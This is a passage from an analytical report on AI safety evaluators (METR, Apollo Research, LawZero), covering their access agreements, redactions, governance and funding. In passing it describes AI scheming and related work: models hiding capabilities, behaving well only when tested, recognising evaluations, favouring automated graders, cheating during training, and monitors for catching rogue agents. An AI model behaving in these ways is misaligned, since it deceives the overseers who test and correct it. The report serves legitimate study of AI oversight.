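Anthropic had been working with METR on reviews of its risk reports, in which the company explains why it considers its models acceptably safe. Anthropic had considerable control over some of these reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto its publication and redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is weak evidence about the effect of vetoes in general, because the public never sees the reviews that companies veto.

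The same reviewers expected different terms in future. Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and promised that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Apollo Research and others had been calling for evaluators to work inside companies with this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members, with company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but that evaluators could see this material and tell the public their conclusions.

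Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

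METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a disclosure about redactions. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

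Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how one company doubled its pace would help every competitor, and people who worry about rapid AI progress should not want it published. But the same facts are commercially valuable to Anthropic, so it has both a safety reason and a business reason to keep them secret. An outsider can't tell which one led to a particular redaction.

The missing evidence matters more here than it would in a financial audit, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them. The test scores that METR could discuss did not settle the matter either, since they gave an acceleration of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, depending on how they were analysed.

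Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had warned about this in September, writing in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argued that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for terms like "verifying" and "auditing". There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that outsiders cannot check. An accountant's short opinion is informative because other accountants would apply roughly the same rules to the same books. METR had no such rules to apply when it reached its conclusion about Anthropic, and other researchers cannot repeat the analysis without the evidence.

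The conclusion was also repeated without its qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks and had a wide range.

#### METR's criticism of Anthropic's report

METR's access was most useful where it could compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In August, Anthropic published a risk report acknowledging that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed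 this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because readers would reasonably have assumed a comfortable margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator who had only the public documents could have called the wording vague, but could not have shown that the private version was less certain.

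### How the terms compare

| | Frontier Risk Report (May) | Hugging Face investigation (August) | Anthropic's research acceleration (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Deliberate harm by AI agents inside four companies | Seven agreed questions about 26 June to 13 July; how the behaviour arose in training left out | How much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic |
| **Access** | Most capable internal models, their reasoning and specific non-public information | About 1,300 transcripts, message-board data and nine researchers; no use of the main model | Internal data, a private risk report and about fifteen interviews |
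| **Veto** | Companies approved non-public evidence and could leave unnamed | OpenAI could redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| **Publication** | One public report, plus a private report for each company | Public report with most of the quoted reasoning cut or paraphrased | Main conclusions public; most of the most informative evidence withheld |

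METR spent far longer inside Anthropic than the investigators spent at OpenAI, but readers can check less of the Anthropic assessment for themselves. This may be due more to what was being investigated than to the companies. OpenAI's incident was already public and the victim could publish its own account, whereas research methods are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

### Can a company quit when the results are bad?

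The case for assessing companies with their consent is that, for now, the alternative is usually no assessment. Without these agreements, the public would not have an outside account of how OpenAI's agents reasoned during the attack, or know that Anthropic's private estimate was so close to two. The work also reached lawmakers when METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident in September.

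Companies have also kept working with evaluators who criticised them. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. By August, METR was working inside Anthropic with much better access. OpenAI let METR and Redwood employees spend three weeks stress-testing its system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published the result two months after the Hugging Face report.

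But none of these findings clearly forced a company to give up something it badly wanted. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low, and OpenAI's incident was public before the investigators arrived. A harder case would be a finding that made it difficult to release a profitable model, because the company could then decline to renew the agreement or, in an arrangement like the May pilot, leave without outsiders knowing.

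Anthropic might be able to stop working with METR without breaking a promise. It has signed an accord in which companies pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord does not oblige it to keep METR. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Using several evaluators makes it harder for a company to hide a problem from all of them, but it also makes each one easier to replace.

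The possibility of losing access can affect a report even if no company ever withdraws. Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and they admit in a footnote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. Few assessors would volunteer such an admission, and it makes their account more believable, but it is also direct evidence that dependence on access influenced what the public read. Neither METR's refusal of company money nor the roughly $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026 protects against this influence.

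It is hard to say how much those judgement calls mattered. They may have concerned tone or the order of a few paragraphs. METR could help by keeping a record of the changes it makes for this reason and letting someone who doesn't need access, such as a retired judge or government official, review it in confidence.

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy article about the May report, argues that Congress should make third-party evaluation mandatory. A legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing when they disliked the results, and it would give evaluators less reason to soften a report in order to be invited back. To make Anthropic's redacted evidence public, the law would also have to state what a company may keep secret and who settles disputes over it.

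## Apollo Research: from charity project to public benefit corporation

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. A scheming model might hide what it can do, or behave well only when there are signs that someone is checking. Unlike METR, which refuses money from the companies it assesses, Apollo generally asks them for a market fee. In January 2026 Apollo became a for-profit company, which now offers software for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI has since chosen both Apollo and METR for the same programme of outside assessments.

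### How a project became a company

Apollo launched on 29 May 2023, according to Apollo Research's *Our blog*, and operated under a fiscal sponsor. By its first anniversary, it had one team evaluating models, another studying their inner workings and a small one working on policy (Apollo Research, 2024).

On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It had said publicly since 2023 that it might do this, and it reports that it was open about the possibility with the foundations that funded it. Apollo said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing fast and that a non-profit would struggle to keep up. It also said that safety tools lagged so far behind AI that catching up would take a much larger organisation. It expected AI safety to become a large market as agents spread through the economy, and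 it wanted to shape that market.

Demand for evaluations seems the weakest of these reasons, because a charity can charge for evaluations, and Apollo's policy before the conversion was to do so. But a charity can't sell shares, which makes it hard to hire a large engineering team now against income it hopes to have in five years, as software companies often need to do. The conversion therefore makes most sense as a way to pay for a product.

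Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted, and bought it from the non-profit at that price. A charity's assets have to serve its charitable purpose, and selling them cheaply to a company with investors would have turned donations into private gain. The non-profit's remaining funds are to support its original mission, for example through work on the science of scheming, though Apollo had not settled the details as of January.

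This is a sensible procedure, but outsiders can't check the result, because the announcement gives neither the price nor the valuer's name. The valuation must also have been difficult, because Apollo expected a large market that did not yet exist. A valuer who looked at current sales would have reached a much lower figure than one who shared Apollo's expectations. Apollo's most valuable assets were probably its staff and its standing with developers. Donors had helped to build both, but a valuation of intellectual property would not normally include either.

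The new company raised a seed round, a start-up's first substantial sale of shares, led by the venture capital firm 50Y. Apollo Research named nine other investors, three of them individuals and none a frontier AI developer. The round was oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than Apollo wanted to take. A company in that position can usually bargain for strong protections for its mission. The announcement does not give the size of the round or the investors' rights, so it is unclear how hard Apollo bargained.

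Apollo also set up a separate product team to turn its research into tools. Donors still partly fund its policy work and some of its research, so they may be paying for discoveries that the product team later sells.

### The mission seats

Apollo's main published safeguard against putting profit first is to reserve the third and sixth seats on its board of directors for "mission directors". They must be independent of the company and its funders, and they have a special mandate that lets them put the mission before other considerations. In January the board had three seats, so the sixth did not yet exist.

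The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast the future of AI at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said he resigned from OpenAI partly because he was losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely.

If every director votes and a proposal needs more than half of the votes, the mission directors' position changes as the board grows:

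| Seats on the board | Mission directors | Other votes needed to pass a proposal | Other votes needed to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (33%) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 (25%) | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 (20%) | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 (33%) | 2 | 1 |

Mission directors cannot pass or block anything at any of these board sizes without votes from other directors. They are weakest on a board of five, and the announcement sets no date for adding a sixth seat. The other directors might prefer to stay at five if they found a mission director difficult.

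A mission director with one vote can still be useful. Directors normally see board papers, and they can ask awkward questions and resign publicly, which would embarrass a company that depends on trust. The special mandate also frees a mission director from having to balance competing interests, as a PBC's directors ordinarily must. But it does not oblige anyone to put the mission first, and it does not change the other directors' duties.

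The announcement does not say who appoints mission directors, who can remove them or how long they serve, which matters more than how many votes they have. Shareholders normally elect and can dismiss a company's directors, so without a special rule the owners of most of the shares could replace Kokotajlo with someone less strict. It is also unclear whether mission directors must consent to a sale of the company, a change to its stated purpose or the abolition of their own seats. A veto over those decisions would matter more than another seat. Apollo said in January that it was still working on further governance mechanisms, so some of these protections may follow.

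The independence requirement also has a gap, because it covers Apollo and its funders but does not mention the developers that Apollo evaluates. Kokotajlo is unlikely to be lenient with OpenAI, but the published wording does not clearly rule out a successor who works for a developer.

### Evaluating possible customers

Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors coding agents and is meant to catch dangerous behaviour before it causes an incident. Apollo Research planned to sell it first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, including the developers whose models it evaluates. Selling to those developers would create a conflict of interest, but this may still be only a prospect, because there appears to be no public record of any of them buying Watcher.

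Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published two months before the conversion, has four rules on conflicts. Apollo does not accept:

- payment that depends on the outcome of its work
- separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate
- the involvement of anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation
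- work that would result in a misrepresentation of its research

A developer might pay Apollo $500,000 for an evaluation and $3 million a year for Watcher, and the evaluation might go badly for the developer. The first rule allows the Watcher fee because it does not formally depend on the result, although the developer could decline to renew. The rule on grants and investments also allows the fee, because it is a purchase. The rule on financial interests covers staff with a stake in the developer but does not mention staff with a stake in Apollo, whose shares could lose value if the developer cancelled. Apollo would refuse to misrepresent its findings, but the more likely harm is a series of defensible choices about tone and emphasis, like those the Hugging Face investigators admitted making for the sake of future access.

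The rules were reasonable for an organisation that sold evaluations, but one that also sells software needs another rule. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter provides it, stating that organisations with embedded evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developers. Kokotajlo signed the letter in a personal capacity. A large sale of Watcher to OpenAI would break the condition he endorsed, and as mission director he would be well placed to object.

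The problem is sharpest when Apollo evaluates monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposed that embedded evaluators test whether a developer's monitors cover all internal uses of its agents, would detect a rogue deployment and deserve trust. Marius Hobbhahn is Apollo's chief executive, and Apollo Research's *About Apollo* also lists him under "Monitoring & Product". Developers often build their monitors from their own models, so Apollo would be assessing an alternative to Watcher, and a harsh report could help it sell Watcher. If the developer had already bought Watcher, Apollo would be assessing its own product. The assessment might be excellent in either case, but readers would have good reason to doubt it.

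Keeping the product team separate only partly solves this, because both teams answer to the same chief executive and board. A firmer rule would bar Apollo from selling Watcher to any company it had evaluated in the previous two years, but Apollo would then lose some of its most obvious customers. A milder rule would require Apollo to state, at the top of each evaluation, the value of all its other business with the developer. Readers could then at least see whether the software contract was worth more than the evaluation.

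### Was a company the right choice?

The best argument for conversion is that it could make Apollo less dependent on the few donors who dominate AI safety funding. Apollo plans to start at the frontier and then adapt its tools for a broader market. If thousands of ordinary businesses eventually paid for its monitor, Watcher, losing any single donor or developer would do little damage. A monitor can also reduce harm directly by catching an agent's harmful actions as they happen, whereas an evaluation helps only if somebody acts on it.

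That is a good argument for putting the product in a company, but it doesn't explain why the evaluators had to join the company too. A new company could have licensed the research and sold Watcher while the evaluators stayed in a charity. METR and Transluce both do embedded work as non-profits, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and temporary workspace. Splitting Apollo would have had drawbacks, since the two halves would have competed for the same few experts and the product might have become disconnected from the research. Still, creating a company later is much easier for a charity that has kept its evaluators than removing investors who already own part of an evaluator.

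The combined company looks like a reasonable way to make safety tools but a worse way to produce findings that sceptics will believe, though how much worse depends on who its customers are.

### From thought experiment to pre-release test

Apollo has had more success than most safety organisations in turning a theoretical worry into something companies test for. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) recalled that concerns about scheming were confined to thought experiments before large language models. The theory was that a model with the wrong goals might see an advantage in appearing to have the right ones. Researchers could do little with this idea until models were capable enough to test.

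In September 2023, Apollo published definitions of strategic deception by AI. For the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, it built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived its user. The following year it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and showed that frontier models could scheme in controlled settings. Those settings gave the models a reason to scheme, so the results did not establish how often models would do so in ordinary use.

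By 2025 Apollo had run evaluations for all the major developers, according to Apollo Research, and was working with OpenAI on training that might make models scheme less. But its tests were already becoming less informative. In March 2025 it reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation. A model that can tell a test from real use can behave well only in the test, so a clean result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

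### Looking inside a training run

In July 2026, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* called for outsiders to examine post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour with examples and rewards. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, but outside evaluators have usually tested only the last one.

A scheming model can escape detection at the end of training only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for researchers to predict how it would act in other situations. An earlier checkpoint may choose less well or have reasoning that is easier to follow. Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to spot during training, but considers it likely and argues that even a plausible chance would justify the work.

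There is some evidence that checkpoints differ in useful ways. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a study in which Apollo examined checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint favoured the automated grader's preferences over the developer's 40% of the time, and a late one 87%. This was one scenario, and favouring the grader is not scheming. But testing only the late checkpoint would not have shown that the tendency had grown during training.

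Apollo Research divides the access it wants into three tiers.

Checkpoint evaluations require access only to the saved models. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and send the results, or let the evaluator use the checkpoints directly and follow up on anything odd. Direct use is more informative, but both arrangements expose large amounts of the models' private reasoning, which a competitor could use to train an imitation. Apollo suggests that evaluators work on the developer's machines, with limits on how much data can leave them.

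Data inspections cover the examples, tasks, reward systems and records of the model's attempts during training. A checkpoint evaluation can show that a model schemes in the evaluator's tests, but the training data can show whether the developer was accidentally rewarding it for scheming, which would be much more worrying. Inspections can also help find the cause. A single bad dataset is fairly easy to replace, whereas a weak pressure spread over hundreds of training tasks is not. However, some secrets in this tier fit into a sentence or two, so an evaluator could remember them however strictly data transfer was limited. Apollo would start with an old training run, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently.

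**Process reviews** examine what the developer did when something went wrong. For example, its staff might notice alarming reasoning and train the model to produce nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds the model may have learned to hide its alarming reasoning. Nobody knows yet how much correction of this kind is too much. Apollo thinks a log of such decisions would be much easier to share than training data, so the third tier may be introduced before the second.

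Developers could do all of this themselves, and they know their own training runs far better than Apollo does. Anthropic already monitors its training, although MINT Research quotes it as admitting that it had "not quantified the effectiveness" of its checks and had found some faulty training tasks only after using them. Apollo accepts that developers are better at finding faults that make a model less useful. It argues for using outsiders because developers have less commercial reason to look for other faults, and because the public can't check a developer's word. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal.

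Alex Mallen raised a more awkward objection in a comment on the proposal when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, posted it online. According to MINT Research, Mallen thought it somewhat more plausible that deceptive aims would emerge while a model was in use than during training. If so, even a perfect assessment of the training run could miss them, and evaluators would also have to watch what models did inside the company.

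### Embedded evaluators

The Hugging Face incident made both kinds of access look more urgent. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced it. The outside investigators' agreement did not allow them to examine how the behaviour arose. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught such an incident. It called for evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's and to see how a company used and supervised its models internally.

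Apollo Research proposed organising this work around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluators would try to verify or disprove. An evaluator with a vague instruction to look for problems can always be said to have looked in the wrong place, whereas a specific claim gives both sides something to argue about. On 1 October, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make about models subverting their developers' control:

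1. Training did not encourage it.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

Six weeks later, OpenAI adopted nearly the same four claims as the scope of a pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, compared with six days for Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI promised selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of its interventions in training, which together included something from each of the three tiers. It also promised access to monitoring systems and to behaviour those systems had flagged.

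Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on publication. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which may help readers see where to look.

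Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had pledged on 12 September. Transluce also called its own six-week pilot "not comparable" to such access. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

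Apollo's pilot was in trouble within three weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Meinke then complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended and an attempt to influence ongoing talks.

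Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI had said its list was for the first stage, and words like "selected" and "relevant" left it much discretion, so it may have meant to start small. But the list included monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, which one part of one training run would hardly cover. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could say something about the first claim for a single model and very little about the other three. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, also judged the access insufficient for the claims Apollo was meant to assess.

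The quarrel is also some evidence that the conversion has not made Apollo too timid to criticise companies it deals with. Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI, one of the most important companies in its market, while the two were still negotiating. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI were also a major customer for Watcher.

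## LawZero: a research laboratory with a recruited board

LawZero is a non-profit laboratory in Montréal that is trying to build a safer kind of AI. It does not mainly test other people's models, so it depends less than METR or Apollo on what companies let it see, but it needs researchers and a lot of computing power, which are expensive. Its founder is Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on deep learning. LawZero recruited most of its directors from outside AI research, with professional help, and has published more about that process than most safety organisations.

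### Origins and staff

LawZero grew out of Mila, a Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded. It had more than 15 researchers when it announced its launch on 3 June 2025, and Mila stayed on as its "operating partner" (LawZero, 2025). Many of LawZero's researchers have connections to Mila, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). As late as November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* credited Mila with building LawZero's system.

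Bengio shares the presidency with Sam Ramadori. Bengio directs the science, and Ramadori, as executive director, runs the organisation. Ramadori was previously chief executive of Brainbox AI, a startup that uses AI to make buildings more energy-efficient. LawZero hired him to expand the technical team, raise more donations and put its governance plans into effect. It makes sense to leave Bengio free to focus on the science, but it is unclear which president would prevail if they disagreed about, say, a partnership with a company.

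In February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that LawZero was raising money to grow to more than 200 staff, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. Many of the people it would want already work for frontier AI developers. In October, Bengio published an open letter to them, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Few employers can make such a personal appeal. Bengio seems sincere, but his laboratory is hiring and could benefit if they leave.

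### How LawZero chose its board

On 15 January 2026, LawZero (2026) announced six directors and the first member of a Global Advisory Council. It had help with recruitment and governance from the executive search firm Egon Zehnder, the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais and the Bridgespan Group, which advises non-profits.

A search firm can look for candidates beyond the founder's friends, which is useful in a field where the same people often sit on several boards. But the firm works for its client, and a founder can still choose favourites from its list. LawZero did not say who made the final choice.

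| Member | Background | Listed tie to Bengio or Mila |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria Eitel** (chair) | Business and philanthropy: founded the Nike Foundation | None |
| **Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar** | Law and policy: heads the Carnegie Endowment, former California Supreme Court justice | None |
| **Yuval Noah Harari** | History: author of *Sapiens* | None |
| **Sir John Rose** | Industry: former chief executive of Rolls-Royce | None |
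| **Valérie Pisano** | Management: chief executive of Mila | Runs the institute that incubated LawZero |
| **Yoshua Bengio** | AI research | Founder of both |
| **Stefan Löfven** (council) | Politics: former prime minister of Sweden | None |

If each director has one vote, the four without a listed tie can outvote Bengio and Pisano. Apollo's single mission director, by comparison, cannot block a decision without other directors' votes. Pisano would have a conflict of interest if LawZero and Mila disagreed about money, staff or ownership of an idea, and the usual solution would be for her to leave the room while the board dealt with it.

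Judging by the published biographies, Bengio is the only director who has built AI systems. He wanted other kinds of people on the board because even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", as he told Goldman (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*. LawZero would have to decide whom to work with, how to share its results and how to stop them from becoming "a tool of domination". A former judge or a historian may well be better at those decisions than another machine-learning professor.

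But the board depends heavily on Bengio to decide whether the science is working. OpenAI's old board had a similar weakness, because it learned about risks from people the chief executive had appointed. In the same interview, Bengio described how people at AI companies avoid thoughts that threaten their view of themselves, and said he had once done the same. He is now "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible, and nobody else on the board seems well placed to tell him whether he is right. LawZero could add two AI researchers who have never worked with him, or pay an outside reviewer who reports to the chair.

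The directors' stated priorities for 2026, which were to help with fundraising, computing strategy and LawZero's global presence, were also more ordinary than Bengio's account of their role. LawZero may have chosen some directors partly because their fame gives it access to influential people. This isn't improper, but a director who has just helped to win a large grant may find it harder to object to the funder's wishes.

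LawZero also did not say in its announcement how long directors serve, who chooses their successors, or whether the board can remove Bengio. These rules would matter most in a serious dispute. The council's powers are also unclear, because its name suggests that it only gives advice, but LawZero said that the board and council together would "ensure strategic oversight".

### From donors to two governments

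LawZero began with about US$30 million. Its early donors included the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology; Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor; Coefficient Giving; and Schmidt Sciences. Another was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which mainly distributes other people's gifts, so naming it doesn't identify the original donors. Be Giant puts the launch funding at $40 million, probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* that the total had passed US$35 million by August 2025. The Gates Foundation had just agreed to a grant, but LawZero did not disclose its size.

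Governments then became much more important to LawZero. In February 2026, Canada signed a letter of intent to back it. That month, Canada and Germany also signed a declaration that named LawZero's kind of work as a possible area for cooperation. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), the two countries' new alliance aimed to strengthen their own AI capacity and make them less dependent on others' technology.

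On 16 September, the two governments committed up to C$300 million, roughly six times what LawZero had reported raising by August 2025. Riehl reported that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) described "a commitment of up to" that sum. LawZero plans to hire hundreds of people, so it needs to know how likely it is to receive the full amount.

The money will pay for more scientists and a large computing system, part of it in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero will also open an office in Berlin. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, describes these plans and mentions no conditions on research, publication or ownership of the results. The funding agreement does not appear to be public, so there may be conditions that Fortin does not mention. The Canadian computers and the Berlin office suggest that each government expects some benefit in its own country.

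LawZero chose to be a non-profit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". So far it seems well insulated from the market, since it has no shareholders and doesn't yet need to sell anything. Non-profit status alone would not have been enough, since OpenAI also began as a non-profit and later added a for-profit arm to raise investment. Public money lets LawZero buy computing power without adding one.

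It is much harder to see how LawZero is protected from pressure by governments that may supply most of its budget. Solomon welcomed the funding as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms", while LawZero describes AI as a global public good. These aims could conflict if, for example, a Chinese developer wanted to use LawZero's system and the Canadian government objected. LawZero might also hesitate to criticise Canadian AI policy when its grant was due for renewal.

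Nichols (2026) reports in *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* that Mila was negotiating its own federal funding in September, which Solomon put "in the tens of millions". If LawZero's board ever had to refuse a request from Ottawa, Pisano would also have to consider how a refusal might affect Mila.

Publicly funded researchers can remain politically independent. Many university researchers live on public grants and criticise ministers freely, because tenure and grant rules protect them. LawZero could show that it has similar protection by publishing the parts of its agreement that cover who owns the results, whether either government gets early or exclusive use of them, and when a government may stop paying. Having two government funders also helps a little, if LawZero could survive losing one.

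### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

Developers usually train a language model to imitate human writing, then reward it for answers that people like. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that both stages can give a model goals that nobody intended. The model may pick up drives such as self-preservation from imitating people, and may learn to flatter them because it is rewarded for pleasing them. LawZero's alternative, Scientist AI, is a design for a system that predicts what is true and has no goals for what happens as a result.

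LawZero's work starts with the training data. Suppose a web page contains "This drug is harmless." An ordinary model learns to write similar sentences. LawZero would record only that a certain author made this claim on a certain date, and treat whether the drug is harmless as a separate, unknown fact. The system has to estimate that fact because it may help explain why the author made the claim, though the author might also have been mistaken or paid by the manufacturer. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs count as established facts.

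A model called the Predictor then learns to estimate how likely a statement is, given all this evidence. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by correctly updating prior assumptions on the data. The Predictor can give an estimate directly, or a component called the Explainer can first generate intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. People can read these steps afterwards.

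The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the Predictor never gets a reward or penalty for what happens after someone uses its answers. If it forecasts a bank run and the forecast causes one, its training can't reward it for being right. Developers also can't pick the version of the model that did best in real use. They can add the bank run to a later model's training data, but only as another event to explain.

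To use the Predictor as a guardrail, a company would place it between an AI agent and the world. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent about to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely consequences, and separate software compares them with preset limits. LawZero measures the difference in the log-odds of harm between acting and abstaining, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). If the patch has a 1% chance of causing a serious failure and doing nothing has a 0.1% chance, installing it raises the odds about tenfold, a difference of about 2.3 in natural logarithms. A limit of 0.7, which allows the odds to double, would block the patch.

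### The safety case of July 2026

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced one for the Predictor on 2 July. Its central result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would let serious harm through its own guardrail:

**chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R**

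To define R, Bengio and colleagues imagine all possible Predictors before training and group them by how far their probabilities are from the correct ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

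They argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. To help an agent take over a company's computers, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way, which random errors would almost never produce. They expect C to be small because nothing in training directly rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so any increase would have to come from an accidental correlation.

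The inequality is proved, but it is reassuring only to the extent that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but measure neither in a working system. They also specify what the software that sorts claims from facts must achieve, but do not supply a finished algorithm. In the July paper they therefore argue for a design, and someone still has to show that a real model fits it.

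The paper also has a narrow scope. It excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and inputs designed to fool the system. It doesn't establish that agents built on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors together, would be safe. These exclusions are reasonable in a mathematical paper, but a company would have to deal with all of them before relying on the guardrail.

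### Doubts about the design

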